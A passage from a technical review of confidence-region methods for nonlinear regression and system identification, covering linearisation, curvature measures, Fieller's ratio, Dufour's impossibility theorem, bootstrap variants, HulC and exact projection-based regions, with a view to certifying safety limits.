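Groundwater models show similar differences in shape. Vugrin, Swiler and Roberts, in *Confidence region estimation techniques for nonlinear regression*, compared three methods on one synthetic problem and two sets of well tests. The F-test and log-likelihood regions resembled each other, while the linearised regions differed from both. This is weak evidence that either of the first two is right, because with Gaussian noise both follow contours of the same sum of squares. According to the manual for iTOUGH2, a program for fitting models of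 underground flow, a linearised region may be very poor in both size and shape when the model is nonlinear.

### Dynamical systems

In an output-error model, the output depends on past inputs through a dynamical system, and noise affects only the measurement of that output. Den Dekker, Bombois and Van den Hof (2008), in *Finite Sample Confidence Regions for Parameters in Prediction Error Identification*, simulated such a system with four unknown parameters, a random input signal and Gaussian noise. They generated 50,000 datasets at each of several record lengths up to 1,000 points, which was enough to estimate each coverage rate to within about half a percentage point.

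At short record lengths the ellipsoid was unreliable. The likelihood-ratio region did much better, although its coverage still differed significantly from 95%. The lack-of-fit region had the correct coverage at every length, as theory predicts for this model with Gaussian noise. The coverage of the other two regions approached 95% as the records grew longer. Other systems from the same class gave similar results.

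The study's results suggest that much of the unreliability comes from treating θ̂ as if it were θ* when computing the region's size and shape. One region avoids the Taylor expansion behind the classical ellipsoid but still computes the covariance entirely from the estimate, and it was unreliable too. Another recomputes part of the covariance at each candidate θ, and it performed about as well as the likelihood-ratio region.

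The type of dynamical model also matters. Bittanti, Campi and Garatti (2002), in *New results on the asymptotic theory of system identification*, characterise situations in which asymptotic ellipsoids are unreliable. Garatti, Campi and Bittanti (2004), in *Assessing the quality of identified models through the asymptotic theory*, identify the standard model classes for which the asymptotic theory is safe to use in applications. This helps engineers choose a model class, but it does not give the coverage at a particular record length.

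### Can curvature warn of a failure?

Linearisation can fail because the surface formed by a model's predictions is curved, or because the parameter values are unevenly spaced on it. In 1980 Bates and Watts introduced a numerical measure of each problem.

If θ moves at constant velocity d, the predictions trace a curve on the surface with velocity Jd and some acceleration. The part of the acceleration perpendicular to the tangent plane comes from the bending of the surface, and the part within the plane comes from the choice of parameters. Dividing the length of each part by |Jd|², taking the maximum over all directions and multiplying by s√p gives the dimensionless intrinsic and parameter-effects curvatures, respectively.

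The usual advice is to trust the linear approximation if both curvature measures are below a cutoff. *A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature* (Cook and Witmer, 1984) uses 1/√F, where F is the threshold that sets the size of the ellipsoid. At this cutoff, the surface's radius of curvature equals the radius of the confidence region on the tangent plane. Peddada and Haseman use half that value, so the cutoff is partly a matter of convention.

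The ellipsoid may be unreliable when curvature of either kind is high. Only intrinsic curvature matters for the likelihood-ratio region, because the choice of parameters does not affect that region. Chen and Jennrich report that Bates and Watts found the surface fairly flat in most of a large collection of real problems, which would explain why likelihood-ratio regions do well in so many simulations. For surfaces with significant intrinsic curvature, Hamilton, Watts and Bates (1982), in *Accounting for Intrinsic Nonlinearity in Nonlinear Regression Parameter Inference Regions*, replace the flat approximation with a quadratic one, which turns the sphere on the tangent plane into an ellipsoid.

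In the decay example, the intrinsic curvature at the true values is about 0.015 and the parameter-effects curvature about 0.026. The cutoffs at 95% are 0.56 and 0.28, so the ellipse should be a good approximation. With five times the noise, the curvatures grow to 0.08 and 0.13, still below both cutoffs. But if the engineer describes the decay by its time constant instead of its rate, the parameter-effects curvature is 0.72, above both cutoffs. The two descriptions led to opposite verdicts on a safety limit of 0.45. Judging by curvature, the ellipse should be more accurate for the rate, which led to the refusal.

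Curvature measures can give false alarms and can also miss serious errors. Cook and Witmer fitted a three-parameter growth curve to the weights of 35 pens of turkeys. The parameter-effects curvature was 1.14, about twice their cutoff, yet the linearised interval for one parameter was −9.58 to −4.67 and the exact interval was −9.68 to −5.06. They judged the approximation reasonable. They found the opposite problem with the ratio of two means, where the surface is flat. When the estimated numerator was zero and the estimated denominator was three standard errors from zero, the curvature was 0.33, below the cutoff of 0.41. But the exact interval for the ratio was 32% longer than the linearised one, and the boundaries of the joint regions differed by 67% on average.

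Curvature is also a poor guide to how badly a region will fail. In the Hill model simulations tabulated above, as the number of animals per dose increased, the median parameter-effects curvature went from 55 to 63 to 49, while coverage for b rose from 75% to 85% to 89%. Because the measure is a maximum over all directions, it did not indicate that the interval for d was conservative in the same datasets.

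### A ratio with a denominator near zero

The ratio of two means is simple enough to work out completely. Let X and Y be independent Gaussian estimates with standard error 1 and true means μ_X and μ_Y, and let ψ = μ_Y/μ_X. Linearisation gives the 95% interval

Y/X ± 1.96·√(1 + (Y/X)²)/|X|.

Fieller's method tests each candidate ψ₀ instead. If ψ₀ is the true ratio, then Y − ψ₀X is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 + ψ₀². The region therefore keeps every ψ₀ for which (Y − ψ₀X)² ≤ 3.84(1 + ψ₀²), or equivalently

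(X² − 3.84)ψ₀² − 2XYψ₀ + (Y² − 3.84) ≤ 0.

Its coverage is exactly 95% for every μ_Y and every nonzero μ_X, because the test involves no approximation. The form of the solution depends on the sign of X² − 3.84:

| X | Y | Linearisation interval | Fieller's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.65 to 0.65 | −0.86 to 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 3 | −0.92 to 4.92 | everything below −6.18 or above 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.77 to 3.77 | every real number |

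If |X| is above 1.96, the data rule out a zero denominator at the 5% level and Fieller's region is an ordinary interval. In the middle row, the denominator could be zero or close to it, with either sign, so the ratio could be very large, with either sign. The numerator is clearly positive, though, which excludes ratios near zero. In the last row, both means could be zero, so the data exclude no value of the ratio.

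The linearisation interval is finite whenever X is nonzero, so its coverage can be very low. Suppose μ_X = 0.001 and μ_Y = 0.1, so the true ratio is 100. The interval contains 100 only when X falls within about 0.14·√|Y| of zero, which occurs in about 9% of datasets. For a true ratio of 10,000, with μ_X = 0.00001, coverage is below 1%. We can bring coverage as close to zero as we like by choosing a larger ratio and a smaller denominator.

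This is relevant to the decay model because the decay rate b is the signal's initial rate of fall divided by its initial height a. A small a therefore means a small denominator.

### Dufour's theorem

Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics*, proved that no cleverer bounded interval can solve this problem. The theorem concerns a quantity ψ(θ), which may be one parameter, several, or a function of them. It assumes that there is a set Θ₀ of parameter values with three properties:

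- Near Θ₀, ψ can take any value in an unbounded set. For each such value, some sequence of parameter values outside Θ₀ has that value of ψ throughout and converges to a point of Θ₀.
- Every point of Θ₀ gives the data the same distribution.
- Along those sequences, the distribution of the data converges to the distribution at Θ₀.

The result also requires technical conditions on measurability, and the datasets on the borderline between including and excluding a given value must have probability zero at Θ₀. Under these assumptions, any region for ψ with coverage of at least 1 − α outside Θ₀ is unbounded with probability at least 1 − α at Θ₀. A region that is always bounded therefore has worst-case coverage of zero, whatever its nominal level.

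The decay model shows why. Here b is the quantity of interest and can take any real value, and Θ₀ is the set where a = 0 and the data are pure noise. A valid 95% region must contain the value 1,000, for example, with probability at least 95% when b = 1,000, however small a is. As a approaches 0, the data become indistinguishable from pure noise, so by continuity the region must also contain 1,000 with probability at least 95% when the data are pure noise. The same argument applies to every other value of b. Since the region must contain each arbitrarily large value with probability at least 95% when the data are pure noise, it must be unbounded at least 95% of the time in that case.

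If a region is always bounded, its real coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero. On pure noise, the probability that the region contains b tends to zero as b grows. For each b, a small enough value of a makes the real coverage almost equal to that probability.

Assuming that a is not exactly zero does not help, because the proof uses only values near zero. Dufour notes that corrected standard errors, series expansions and the bootstrap cannot help either if the resulting region is always bounded. The Fisher-information ellipsoid is bounded whenever its covariance estimate is invertible, so it has zero worst-case coverage in every model that meets the conditions. If the noise is Gaussian, a valid region must have some chance of being unbounded at every θ, even far from Θ₀, though that chance may be negligible.

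One of Dufour's examples is the long-run effect of a permanent change in an input. In a simple dynamic model, this effect is β/(1 − λ), where λ measures how much of the last output carries over to the next, so the denominator approaches zero as λ approaches 1. The system that den Dekker and colleagues simulated has the same structure, and its long-run output per unit of constant input is 0.1919/0.0191, or about 10. A small error in the denominator would change this figure greatly, and many safety limits concern this kind of steady output.

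### What the theorem leaves open

Zero worst-case coverage does not determine the coverage at a particular θ*. In the decay example, a is about 62 standard errors from zero, and nothing, including the curvature measures, suggests that the ellipse is badly wrong there. Using a valid region would have little downside in such a case. For example, Fieller's region is unbounded only when the estimated denominator is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which practically never happens when the true denominator is 62 standard errors from zero.

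If physics limits b to between 0 and 5, the zero-coverage result no longer applies, but the data are no more informative about b. Dufour shows that when a parameter's range is bounded, a valid region must span the whole range with probability at least 1 − 2α at Θ₀. When a is near zero, a 95% region for b would therefore have to stretch from 0 to 5 in at least about 90% of datasets.

A lower limit on a, such as a ≥ 1, solves the problem at a = 0, but b still needs an upper limit. At b = 100 the signal has fallen to 0.005% of its initial height by the second measurement, so it is hard to tell b = 100 from b = 1,000 using the data. Without an upper limit on b, the coverage of an always-bounded region would again tend to zero as b increases.

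Likelihood-ratio regions can be unbounded, so the theorem does not rule them out. In the ratio problem, inverting the likelihood-ratio test gives Fieller's region, which has exact coverage if the threshold comes from the right distribution. For a class of economic models with weakly identified parameters, Dufour derives an upper bound on the distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic that holds for all parameter values, which gives a valid but conservative region. But the ability to be unbounded is necessary, not sufficient, for valid coverage, and Wilks's threshold may still be invalid at finite sample sizes.

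An unbounded region can still be useful to a verifier, because refusing a certificate is often the right response to it. Suppose the decay model allows negative b, meaning that the signal grows. With b = −5 and a = 10·exp(−50), the output is still below one ten-millionth at 6.3 s, the time of the last measurement, but reaches 10 at ten seconds. No realistic dataset from the first 6.3 s could reveal this signal, so measurements that look like pure noise don't show that the output at ten seconds will be safe.

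In other cases the verifier can certify the system from an unbounded region, because the data must limit the safety property but need not limit every parameter. For example, if b cannot be negative, then a·exp(−10b) is never more than a. A region that contains every b ≥ 0 but only values of a up to 0.3 therefore proves that the output at ten seconds stays below 0.31.

If an engineer truncates an unbounded region to a box to suit the verification software, Dufour's theorem applies again, unless the engineer knows that θ* lies in the box.

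### What simulations can show about an untested model

Low coverage at a single θ* is enough to prove that a method is not finite-sample valid for that model and design. A measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 datasets and about 0.1 with 50,000. Random error therefore can't explain a coverage of 66% in 1,000 runs.

Good results prove much less, because each simulation tests one θ*, one set of measurement points and one noise distribution. The ratio of means is an extreme example. If the true numerator is zero, the linearisation interval contains the true ratio whenever |Y| ≤ 1.96, so its coverage is at least 95% for every nonzero denominator. An experimenter who simulated only zero numerators could vary the denominator over many orders of magnitude and never discover that coverage can be close to zero when the ratio is large.

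Results also transfer poorly between datasets, even for the same formula, as the two power-law examples showed. For a new model, it is well worth running simulations at θ̂ with the actual measurement points. Poor performance in these simulations is a good reason to distrust the region, but good performance shows only that the method would work if θ* were equal to θ̂, and the two may differ. Simulating at many values across the region helps, though the region may not contain θ*.

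Simulations can guarantee coverage only if they span the whole set of possible parameter values and we can prove a limit on how much coverage changes between the simulated points. That may be feasible for two parameters in a small, known range. But the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the guarantee would still hold only for the noise distribution used in the simulations.

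## Does the bootstrap give a finite-sample guarantee?

The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1979, gives no finite-sample guarantee in general. It builds a confidence region by simulation. The analyst generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model or by resampling the data, refits the parameters to each, and uses the scatter of the refits around θ̂ in place of the unknown scatter of θ̂ around θ*. This needs no derivatives and can capture skewed errors, but the two scatters match exactly only in special cases.

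### Generating the artificial datasets

Every version of the bootstrap starts with the least-squares fit and ends with M refits to artificial datasets, where M is often 1,000. The four main versions differ in how they produce those datasets.

- The parametric bootstrap adds noise from an assumed distribution to the fitted curve. In the decay example, it would add 64 independent Gaussian values with standard deviation s to â·exp(−b̂t). *Quantitative analysis reveals reciprocal regulations underlying recovery dynamics of thymocytes* does this for a model of cell numbers in the mouse thymus, with Gaussian noise on the logarithm of each count.
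- The residual bootstrap adds values drawn with replacement from the residuals. Banks, Holm and Robbins (2009), in *Standard Error Computations for Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems*, first multiply the residuals by √(n/(n − p)), because fitting p parameters makes residuals smaller on average than the noise.
- The pairs bootstrap draws n whole observations (x_t, y_t) with replacement. An artificial dataset for the decay example would omit about 23 of the 64 points on average and repeat others. *Developing a Vial-Scale Methodology for the Measurement of Nucleation Kinetics* uses this version for a crystallisation model whose objective function is too complex for the usual covariance formula.
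- The wild bootstrap keeps each residual at its own input and multiplies it by a random factor with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The first two versions, in their basic form, assume that the noise has the same distribution at every input. The pairs and wild bootstraps allow its variance to change with the input. The wild bootstrap resembles the sign-flipping methods that have exact coverage. However, those methods flip the signs of the residuals at each candidate θ, while the wild bootstrap flips only the signs of the residuals at θ̂, which are not the true noise.

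### From refits to regions

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a parameter's refitted values. *Clonal stochasticity in early NK cell response to mouse cytomegalovirus* computes such intervals from 1,000 refits, and simulates the model with each refit's parameters to get an interval for the prediction at each time. Only 25 of the 1,000 values lie beyond each end of an interval, so the ends have some simulation error. More refits can remove that error, but not the error from having too few data.

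To construct a bootstrap-t interval, the analyst computes (θ̃ − θ̂)/s̃ for every artificial dataset, where θ̃ is the refitted value and s̃ is its standard error. If q_low and q_high are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, the interval runs from θ̂ − q_high·se to θ̂ − q_low·se, where se is the standard error of θ̂. Davidson and MacKinnon (2001), in *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, point out that this is the usual interval with simulated thresholds, so it still depends on the choice of parameters. Percentile intervals don't have this problem, because a monotone change of parameter leaves the order of the refits unchanged or reverses it.

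The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) also uses percentiles of the refits, but it replaces the levels 0.025 and 0.975 with

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96)/(1 − c(z₀ ± 1.96))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the fraction of refits below θ̂. The acceleration c measures how quickly the standard error changes with the parameter, and analysts usually estimate it by leaving out one observation at a time. If 60% of the refits are below θ̂ and c is zero, the interval runs from the 7.3rd to the 99.3rd percentile.

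For a joint region, the analyst has to turn the cloud of refits into a set. A verifier can't just check the refits one by one, because safety at 1,000 separate points doesn't prove safety at the values between them. *An efficient moments-based inference method for within-host bacterial infection dynamics* computes the covariance of the refits and draws the corresponding ellipse, which assumes that the refits are roughly Gaussian. Another option is to keep the likelihood-ratio region and use the refits only to choose its threshold.

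### Why the method is asymptotic

The distribution of a statistic such as (θ̂ − θ*)/se depends in general on θ* and on the noise distribution F. The correct thresholds come from that distribution, but the bootstrap approximates it by using θ̂ in place of θ* and an estimate F̂ in place of F. If both estimates converge and the statistic's distribution changes smoothly with them, the bootstrap thresholds converge to the correct ones, but they may still be wrong at n = 64.

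In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the t statistic has the same distribution for every θ and every noise variance. The parametric bootstrap-t interval therefore has exact coverage, apart from simulation error. The percentile interval does not have exact coverage even in this model. For the slope of a straight line fitted to ten points, a nominal 95% percentile interval from the parametric bootstrap has 91.4% coverage, or 88.2% if the analyst doesn't correct the noise variance estimate for the two fitted parameters. In the decay model, the t statistic's distribution depends on θ*, so the bootstrap-t interval is also approximate.

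For a one-sided confidence limit, the coverage error of the percentile method typically shrinks like n^(−1/2), and that of bootstrap-t and BCa like n^(−1). At n = 64 these rates are 0.125 and 0.016, each multiplied by an unknown factor. In a two-sided interval, the errors at the two ends partly cancel, which narrows the gap between the methods. *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021) proves that the bootstrap is consistent and second-order efficient for deterministic systems whose behaviour looks random. These results are all asymptotic, so they don't guarantee coverage at a finite n. Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman note in *The HulC* (2021) that standard intervals can miss the true value far too often when α is small compared with the coverage error. An error of 0.016 may be tolerable at α = 0.05, but at α = 0.001 it could raise the probability of a false certificate to 0.017,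 which is 17 times the nominal bound.

Davidson and MacKinnon reduce the dependence on θ̂ by testing each candidate value with its own simulation. They fix the parameter of interest at the candidate value, refit the others, and generate artificial data from that restricted fit. They cite an earlier study by Davidson of the model y_t = ρy_{t−1} + u_t, in which the method's coverage over 100,000 simulated datasets was indistinguishable from the nominal level. This makes sense because, once ρ is fixed in that model, only the scale of the noise is unknown, and it cancels from the t statistic if the series starts at zero. In models with more unknown parameters, the simulation still relies on estimates of the parameters that aren't fixed. The method also takes much more computing, since every step of the search for an endpoint needs a new set of artificial datasets.

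### Failures that more refits cannot fix

Weak identification reduces the coverage of the percentile interval even more than that of the linearisation interval. The ratio of two means is again an example. If the true means are 0.1 and 0.001, each estimated with a standard error of 1, the true ratio is 100. The parametric bootstrap redraws both means around their estimates. The percentile interval includes 100 only if at least 2.5% of the redrawn ratios exceed 100, and this requires the estimated numerator to be more than six standard errors from zero. The interval's coverage is therefore below one in a million, compared with about 9% for linearisation.

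Parameter boundaries cause a different problem. Suppose a rate can't be negative, its unconstrained estimate is Gaussian with standard error 1, and the fit replaces negative estimates with zero. If the true rate is 0.1, the fit returns exactly zero in 46% of datasets. In those datasets, the bootstrap-t interval has an upper end of zero and misses the true rate. Its overall coverage is about 50%, while the simpler percentile interval has 97.5% coverage. The higher-order accuracy of bootstrap-t depends on smoothness, which the boundary removes.

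Kuchibhotla and colleagues list other cases in which the bootstrap fails. One is the mean of data with infinite variance, where a few extreme observations dominate both the original estimate and the estimates from resampled data. Another is the upper end of a uniform distribution, estimated by the largest observation. About 63% of resampled datasets contain that observation and return the same estimate, whereas the original estimate practically never equals the true endpoint.

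Refits can also get trapped in local minima. If θ̂ is at the wrong minimum and every search starts there, the refits will probably stay near it. Starting from random points can scatter them across several minima, so that their spread reflects the optimiser as well as the data. In *Reverse-Engineering Post-Transcriptional Regulation of Gap Genes in Drosophila melanogaster*, 1,000 refits for one fruit-fly gene formed two clusters for unclear reasons. The study discarded 568 refits with implausibly small values of one parameter and kept the other 432. The exclusion may be biologically justified, but no bootstrap theorem establishes nominal coverage for an interval computed from the remaining refits. Estimates of some diffusion rates in the same study also clustered at the lower limit of the search.

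### Coverage and cost in practice

Many studies that compare the bootstrap with Fisher information report standard errors but don't measure coverage. Banks and colleagues fitted a logistic growth curve with three unknown parameters to 50 simulated points, using 1,000 refits for the bootstrap. The two methods gave very similar standard errors, but the bootstrap took 4 to 25 seconds and the asymptotic formula less than 0.04 seconds. In the dataset with the highest relative noise, the bootstrap intervals for two of the parameters narrowly excluded the true values, while the asymptotic intervals narrowly included them. One dataset isn't enough to tell which method has better coverage.

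Joshi, Seidel-Morgenstern and Kremling were more positive in *Improved Parameter Estimation and Accuracy Using the Bootstrap Method*. They fitted a five-parameter biochemical network to simulated measurements, refitted it to 500 artificial datasets, and reported that the bootstrap greatly improved predictions of important metabolites over time. However, they generated the measurements with a different model than the one they fitted, so their experiment tests prediction under misspecification, not coverage of a true parameter.

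The bootstrap can be misleading when different parameter values produce identical outputs. In *Uncertainty analysis for non-identifiable dynamical systems*, Fröhlich, Theis and Hasenauer (2014) found this in two models, and had the same problem with Fisher information and with repeated optimisation from different starting points. The best fits in such a model form a curve or surface, and each bootstrap refit returns only one point on it. The refits may cluster tightly even though the data allow any parameter values along the curve or surface.

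Simulations that do measure coverage have had very different results:

- *Sampling through time and phylodynamic inference with coalescent and birth–death models* estimated a rate from simulated evolutionary trees, with 300 simulations in each of two settings. The parametric bootstrap had 95.0% and 93.8% coverage, while profile likelihood under the same approximate model had 80.5% and 75.1%.
- *Prepaid parameter estimation without likelihoods* also found coverage close to 95% for the parametric bootstrap, using 1,000 refits and 100 test parameters.
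- *Transmission of human handedness* tested nominal 95% intervals from the nonparametric bootstrap on 15,000 synthetic datasets. Fewer than 20% contained the true value, for either of the model's two parameters.

A biased estimator could explain the last result. The percentile interval follows the estimates, so it tends to miss the true value when their bias exceeds their scatter. A verifier that used those intervals would have a false-certificate bound above 80%.

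### Bootstrap sets in controller design

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) uses the bootstrap to set the size of the uncertainty sets for a robust controller. The system is linear, and two matrices are unknown, one for how the state evolves and one for the effect of the inputs. Dean and colleagues apply random inputs in several runs, estimate both matrices by least squares, and then simulate new runs from the estimated system with Gaussian noise. They refit the matrices to each simulated experiment and record how far each refitted matrix is from the original estimate. For each matrix, the 100(1 − δ)th percentile of these errors is the radius of a ball around the estimate. They then use a second program to search for a controller that stabilises every system in the two balls.

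Their theorems provide finite-sample error bounds, but those bounds use only the last measurement from each run and would be orders of magnitude larger than the actual errors. The bootstrap can use all the data, and in their simulations its radii approximated the true errors well. They tested systems with three and six state variables and estimated coverage from 2,000 trials.

Dean and colleagues claim only that each ball "intuitively" has coverage of about 1 − δ, and they recommend the theoretical bounds for mission-critical systems, where empirical validation is insufficient. Even if each ball had coverage of exactly 1 − δ, the probability that both contain their true matrices would only be guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2δ. The controller's robustness proof holds for the systems in the balls, but the bootstrap only approximates the probability that the real system is among them.

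### Bounds on the bootstrap's error

A bound on the bootstrap's coverage error at a given n could make it a finite-sample method, because the analyst could choose a higher nominal level to compensate. Spokoiny and Zhilova (2015), in *Bootstrap confidence sets under model misspecification*, proved such a bound for likelihood-ratio regions. Their multiplier bootstrap multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1. For each set of weights, the analyst maximises the weighted log-likelihood and records how far the maximum exceeds its value at the original estimate θ̂. The upper α-quantile of these differences sets the region's threshold.

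For independent and identically distributed data, the coverage error is at most

C·((p + x)³/n)^(1/8),

where C is a generic constant and x controls the probability of exceptional datasets. At α = 0.05, the theorem requires x to be at least about 2.1. With C = 1, two parameters and 64 observations, the bound is 1.01, which is no restriction at all on a probability. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ observations. Spokoiny and Zhilova say that the bound seems "mainly of theoretical interest". They do give explicit expressions for the error terms, but these depend on properties of the unknown data distribution, so a numerical guarantee would require further assumptions about it.

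In simulations the method did much better than its bound. With 50 observations from a linear model with Gaussian noise, nominal 95% regions had these coverages:

| Random weights | 1 parameter | 3 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Gaussian | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Exponential | 94.2% | 91.7% | 82.7% |

The 95.0% in the last column is partly due to luck, since the same weights gave 64.4% coverage at the nominal 75% level. The noise variance was known in these simulations, so the ordinary chi-squared threshold would have given exact coverage.

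When no parameter value makes the model correct, Spokoiny and Zhilova define the target as the best-fitting value. If the misspecification is large, their region is conservative for that value, up to the same kind of error term. *Simultaneous likelihood-based bootstrap confidence sets for a large number of models* (Zhilova, 2015) extends the method to K models at once, provided that (log K)¹²p³/n is small, where p is the largest number of parameters in any model. For ten models, (log K)¹² is about 22,000, so n must be much larger than 22,000p³.

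For a single parameter, Spokoiny and Zhilova improve the rate to n^(−1/2) with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the difference between the distribution of a standardised sum and a Gaussian. We can compute the constant in this bound in the simplest cases. For the mean of 64 uniformly distributed values with known variance, the difference is at most about 0.08 at each end of the interval, which guarantees roughly 80% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, although the real coverage is very close to 95%. For nonlinear least squares, the analyst would also need a numerical bound on the linearisation error.

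### HulC: intervals from separate batches

Kuchibhotla and colleagues avoid estimating the error distribution altogether. Their method, HulC (short for "hull-based confidence"), randomly splits the data into B separate batches, estimates the parameter from each, and returns the interval from the smallest estimate to the largest. The interval misses θ* only if all B estimates are on the same side of it. If each independent estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, which makes the estimator median-unbiased, the probability of a miss is

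2 × (1/2)^B = 2^(1−B).

This is 6.25% for five batches and 3.125% for six. To get exactly 5%, the method uses five batches with probability 0.6 and six with probability 0.4. The analyst must not repeat the random split until it gives a convenient interval.

HulC needs no standard errors or limit theorem, so its finite-sample guarantee depends only on whether the estimator is median-unbiased. When a is known in the decay model, b̂ can be exactly median-unbiased. If the sum of squares falls to a single minimum and then rises, b̂ is above b* exactly when the sum of squares is falling at b*. Its slope there is −2Σ w_t·∂f/∂b, a weighted sum of the noise values. If the noise is continuous, independent and symmetric about zero, this slope is negative with probability 1/2, and HulC has a finite-sample guarantee even though the model is nonlinear. This argument fails when a is also unknown, because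 the slope then depends on the fitted value of a.

If an estimate falls on one side of θ* with probability ½ + Δ, the probability of a miss becomes

(½ − Δ)^B + (½ + Δ)^B.

With six batches, this miss probability stays below 5% as long as Δ is at most 0.098, so the estimator may be too high in about 40% to 60% of datasets. A larger bias requires more batches: 7 for Δ = 0.1, 9 for 0.2, 14 for 0.3 and 29 for 0.4. The version that mixes five and six batches has no margin for bias, and at Δ = 0.1 it misses in 7.3% of datasets. *The HulC* also gives a simpler upper bound, α(1 + B(B − 1)Δ²/2), but in the same case this is 5.75%, which is too low, so the exact formula is safer.

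For most nonlinear models, Δ is unknown and tends to zero only as the batches grow. With six batches, coverage is therefore at least 95% once the sample is large enough, whereas standard and bootstrap intervals may approach 95% from below and never reach it. But the required sample size depends on unknown features of the data distribution. An adaptive version estimates Δ from subsamples, so its guarantee is also asymptotic.

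Splitting the data also makes the interval wider. For Gaussian estimates, six batches give an interval about 58% wider on average than the usual one. In the decay example, the width for b would grow from 0.025 to about 0.040, assuming fits to ten or eleven points behave like fits to all 64.

For two parameters, a box around seven estimates has at least 95% coverage if each coordinate is median-unbiased. The convex hull of the estimates can follow the correlation between a and b, but its guarantee requires every weighted combination of the parameters to be median-unbiased. Under that condition, the hull of estimates from B batches misses θ* with probability B/2^(B−1) (Wendel, 1962). 95% coverage therefore requires nine batches, which leaves about seven data points per batch in the decay example.

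Both shapes are always bounded, so Dufour's theorem limits them too. In the ratio example with a true value of 100, the estimate exceeds 100 in only about 0.3% of datasets. The median bias is therefore about 0.497, and HulC would need more than 900 independent estimates with that median bias to reach 95% coverage.

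## Which regions are guaranteed when the noise distribution is known?

When the analyst knows the noise distribution, several kinds of region have guaranteed coverage at every sample size, however nonlinear the model is. They all use the fact that the residuals at the true parameter value θ* equal the noise, so a test of θ* can have a known error rate without any limit theorem. The regions differ greatly in size, and some of the smaller ones contain parameter values that fit the data very poorly.

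### The chi-squared region

The simplest example is the chi-squared region from the first section, which keeps every θ with S(θ) ≤ σ²·χ²_n(1 − α). Its coverage is exact if the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ². An analyst who knows only an upper bound on σ can use it in place of σ, which raises the limit and cannot reduce the coverage.

The region is larger than necessary because S(θ) contains noise in all n directions, while small changes to the p parameters move the predictions in only p of them. S(θ*) typically varies by about σ²√(2n) from one dataset to the next, and the limit must be loose enough to allow for this variation. The region's width therefore shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Four times as much data makes it about 30% narrower, whereas the width of an efficient region would halve.

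The size of the region can also mislead. If the noise is large, S(θ̂) is close to the limit and the region is tiny, although the data are no more informative than usual. If S(θ̂) is above the limit, the region is empty. In the decay example, this happens in about 7% of datasets at the 90% level, which accounts for most of the 10% in which the region misses θ*. An empty region may also mean that the model is wrong or that σ is larger than assumed.

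### Projecting the residuals

Halperin in 1963 and Hartley in 1964 published exact regions that do not require σ. For each candidate θ, the analyst chooses a p-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of residuals. A matrix P(θ) projects the residual vector ε(θ) onto this subspace. In the form that Furlan and Mortarino use, Hartley's region contains every θ for which

ε(θ)ᵀP(θ)ε(θ) / ε(θ)ᵀ(I − P(θ))ε(θ) ≤ p/(n − p)·F_{p,n−p}(1 − α).

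At θ*, the residual vector is the noise w, and P(θ*) is a fixed matrix because it depends only on θ* and the inputs, not on the measurements. For Gaussian noise, the projected part and the remainder are then independent, as in a linear model, and σ² cancels from the ratio, so the F threshold is exact. Pazman remarks that this result is about linear models and has nothing to do with nonlinear regression.

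Any P(θ) chosen without looking at the measurements gives exact coverage, but the choice affects the region's size. If the analyst picked a random subspace for each θ, the test would reject every θ with probability α, however badly θ fitted the measurements, and the region would be useless.

The tangent plane at θ is a much better choice, with P(θ) = J(θ)(J(θ)ᵀJ(θ))⁻¹J(θ)ᵀ. Furlan and Mortarino take this choice from a 1983 paper by Guseo. A small change in the parameters moves the predictions almost entirely within this plane, so nearly all of the resulting misfit appears in the numerator. The resulting region, called the lack-of-fit region, had correct coverage at every record length in den Dekker and colleagues' simulations. Near θ̂ it is about as small as the likelihood-ratio region. A distribution-free counterpart compares the projected residuals with sign-flipped copies instead of with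 an F threshold.

### Distant values that pass the test

The lack-of-fit region contains every stationary point of S, whether a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, even if the fit there is very poor. This is because J(θ)ᵀε(θ) = 0 at these points, so the projected part of the residuals is zero. The F ratio makes the problem worse because it divides by the remainder, which is largest where the model fits worst. Pazman gives this defect as an important reason not to recommend the region, despite its exact coverage.

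In the decay example, the region can include parameters that fit the data very badly. If b is very large, the predicted signal is a spike at t = 0 followed by zeros, and the tangent plane contains only changes to the first two predictions. With a = 2, the residual sum of squares is about 91, compared with about 0.62 for the best fit. The projection onto the tangent plane accounts for about 3.8 of this, and the remainder is about 87. Their ratio is 0.044, which is below the 90% threshold of 0.077, so the region includes the spike. In a typical dataset, the region has a second piece that starts near b = 13.5 and extends to infinity.

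Knowing σ solves the problem here. *Linearization regions for confidence ellipsoids* (Kubáček and Tesaříková, 2008) gives the exact region for this case, in which the projected part is at most σ²·χ²_p(1 − α). This bound is 0.046 in the decay example, which excludes the spike by a wide margin. Kieffer and Walter's assumption that b is at most 5 would also remove the distant piece.

Stationary points still pass when σ is known, but the analyst can exclude those that fit badly by also testing the remainder. The two parts are independent at θ*, so two tests at the 94.9% level give exactly 0.949² ≈ 90% coverage. In the decay example, this makes the main piece about 14% wider and excludes every θ with a sum of squares above 0.87. I think this trade-off is worthwhile for a verifier, although the combined region can be empty.

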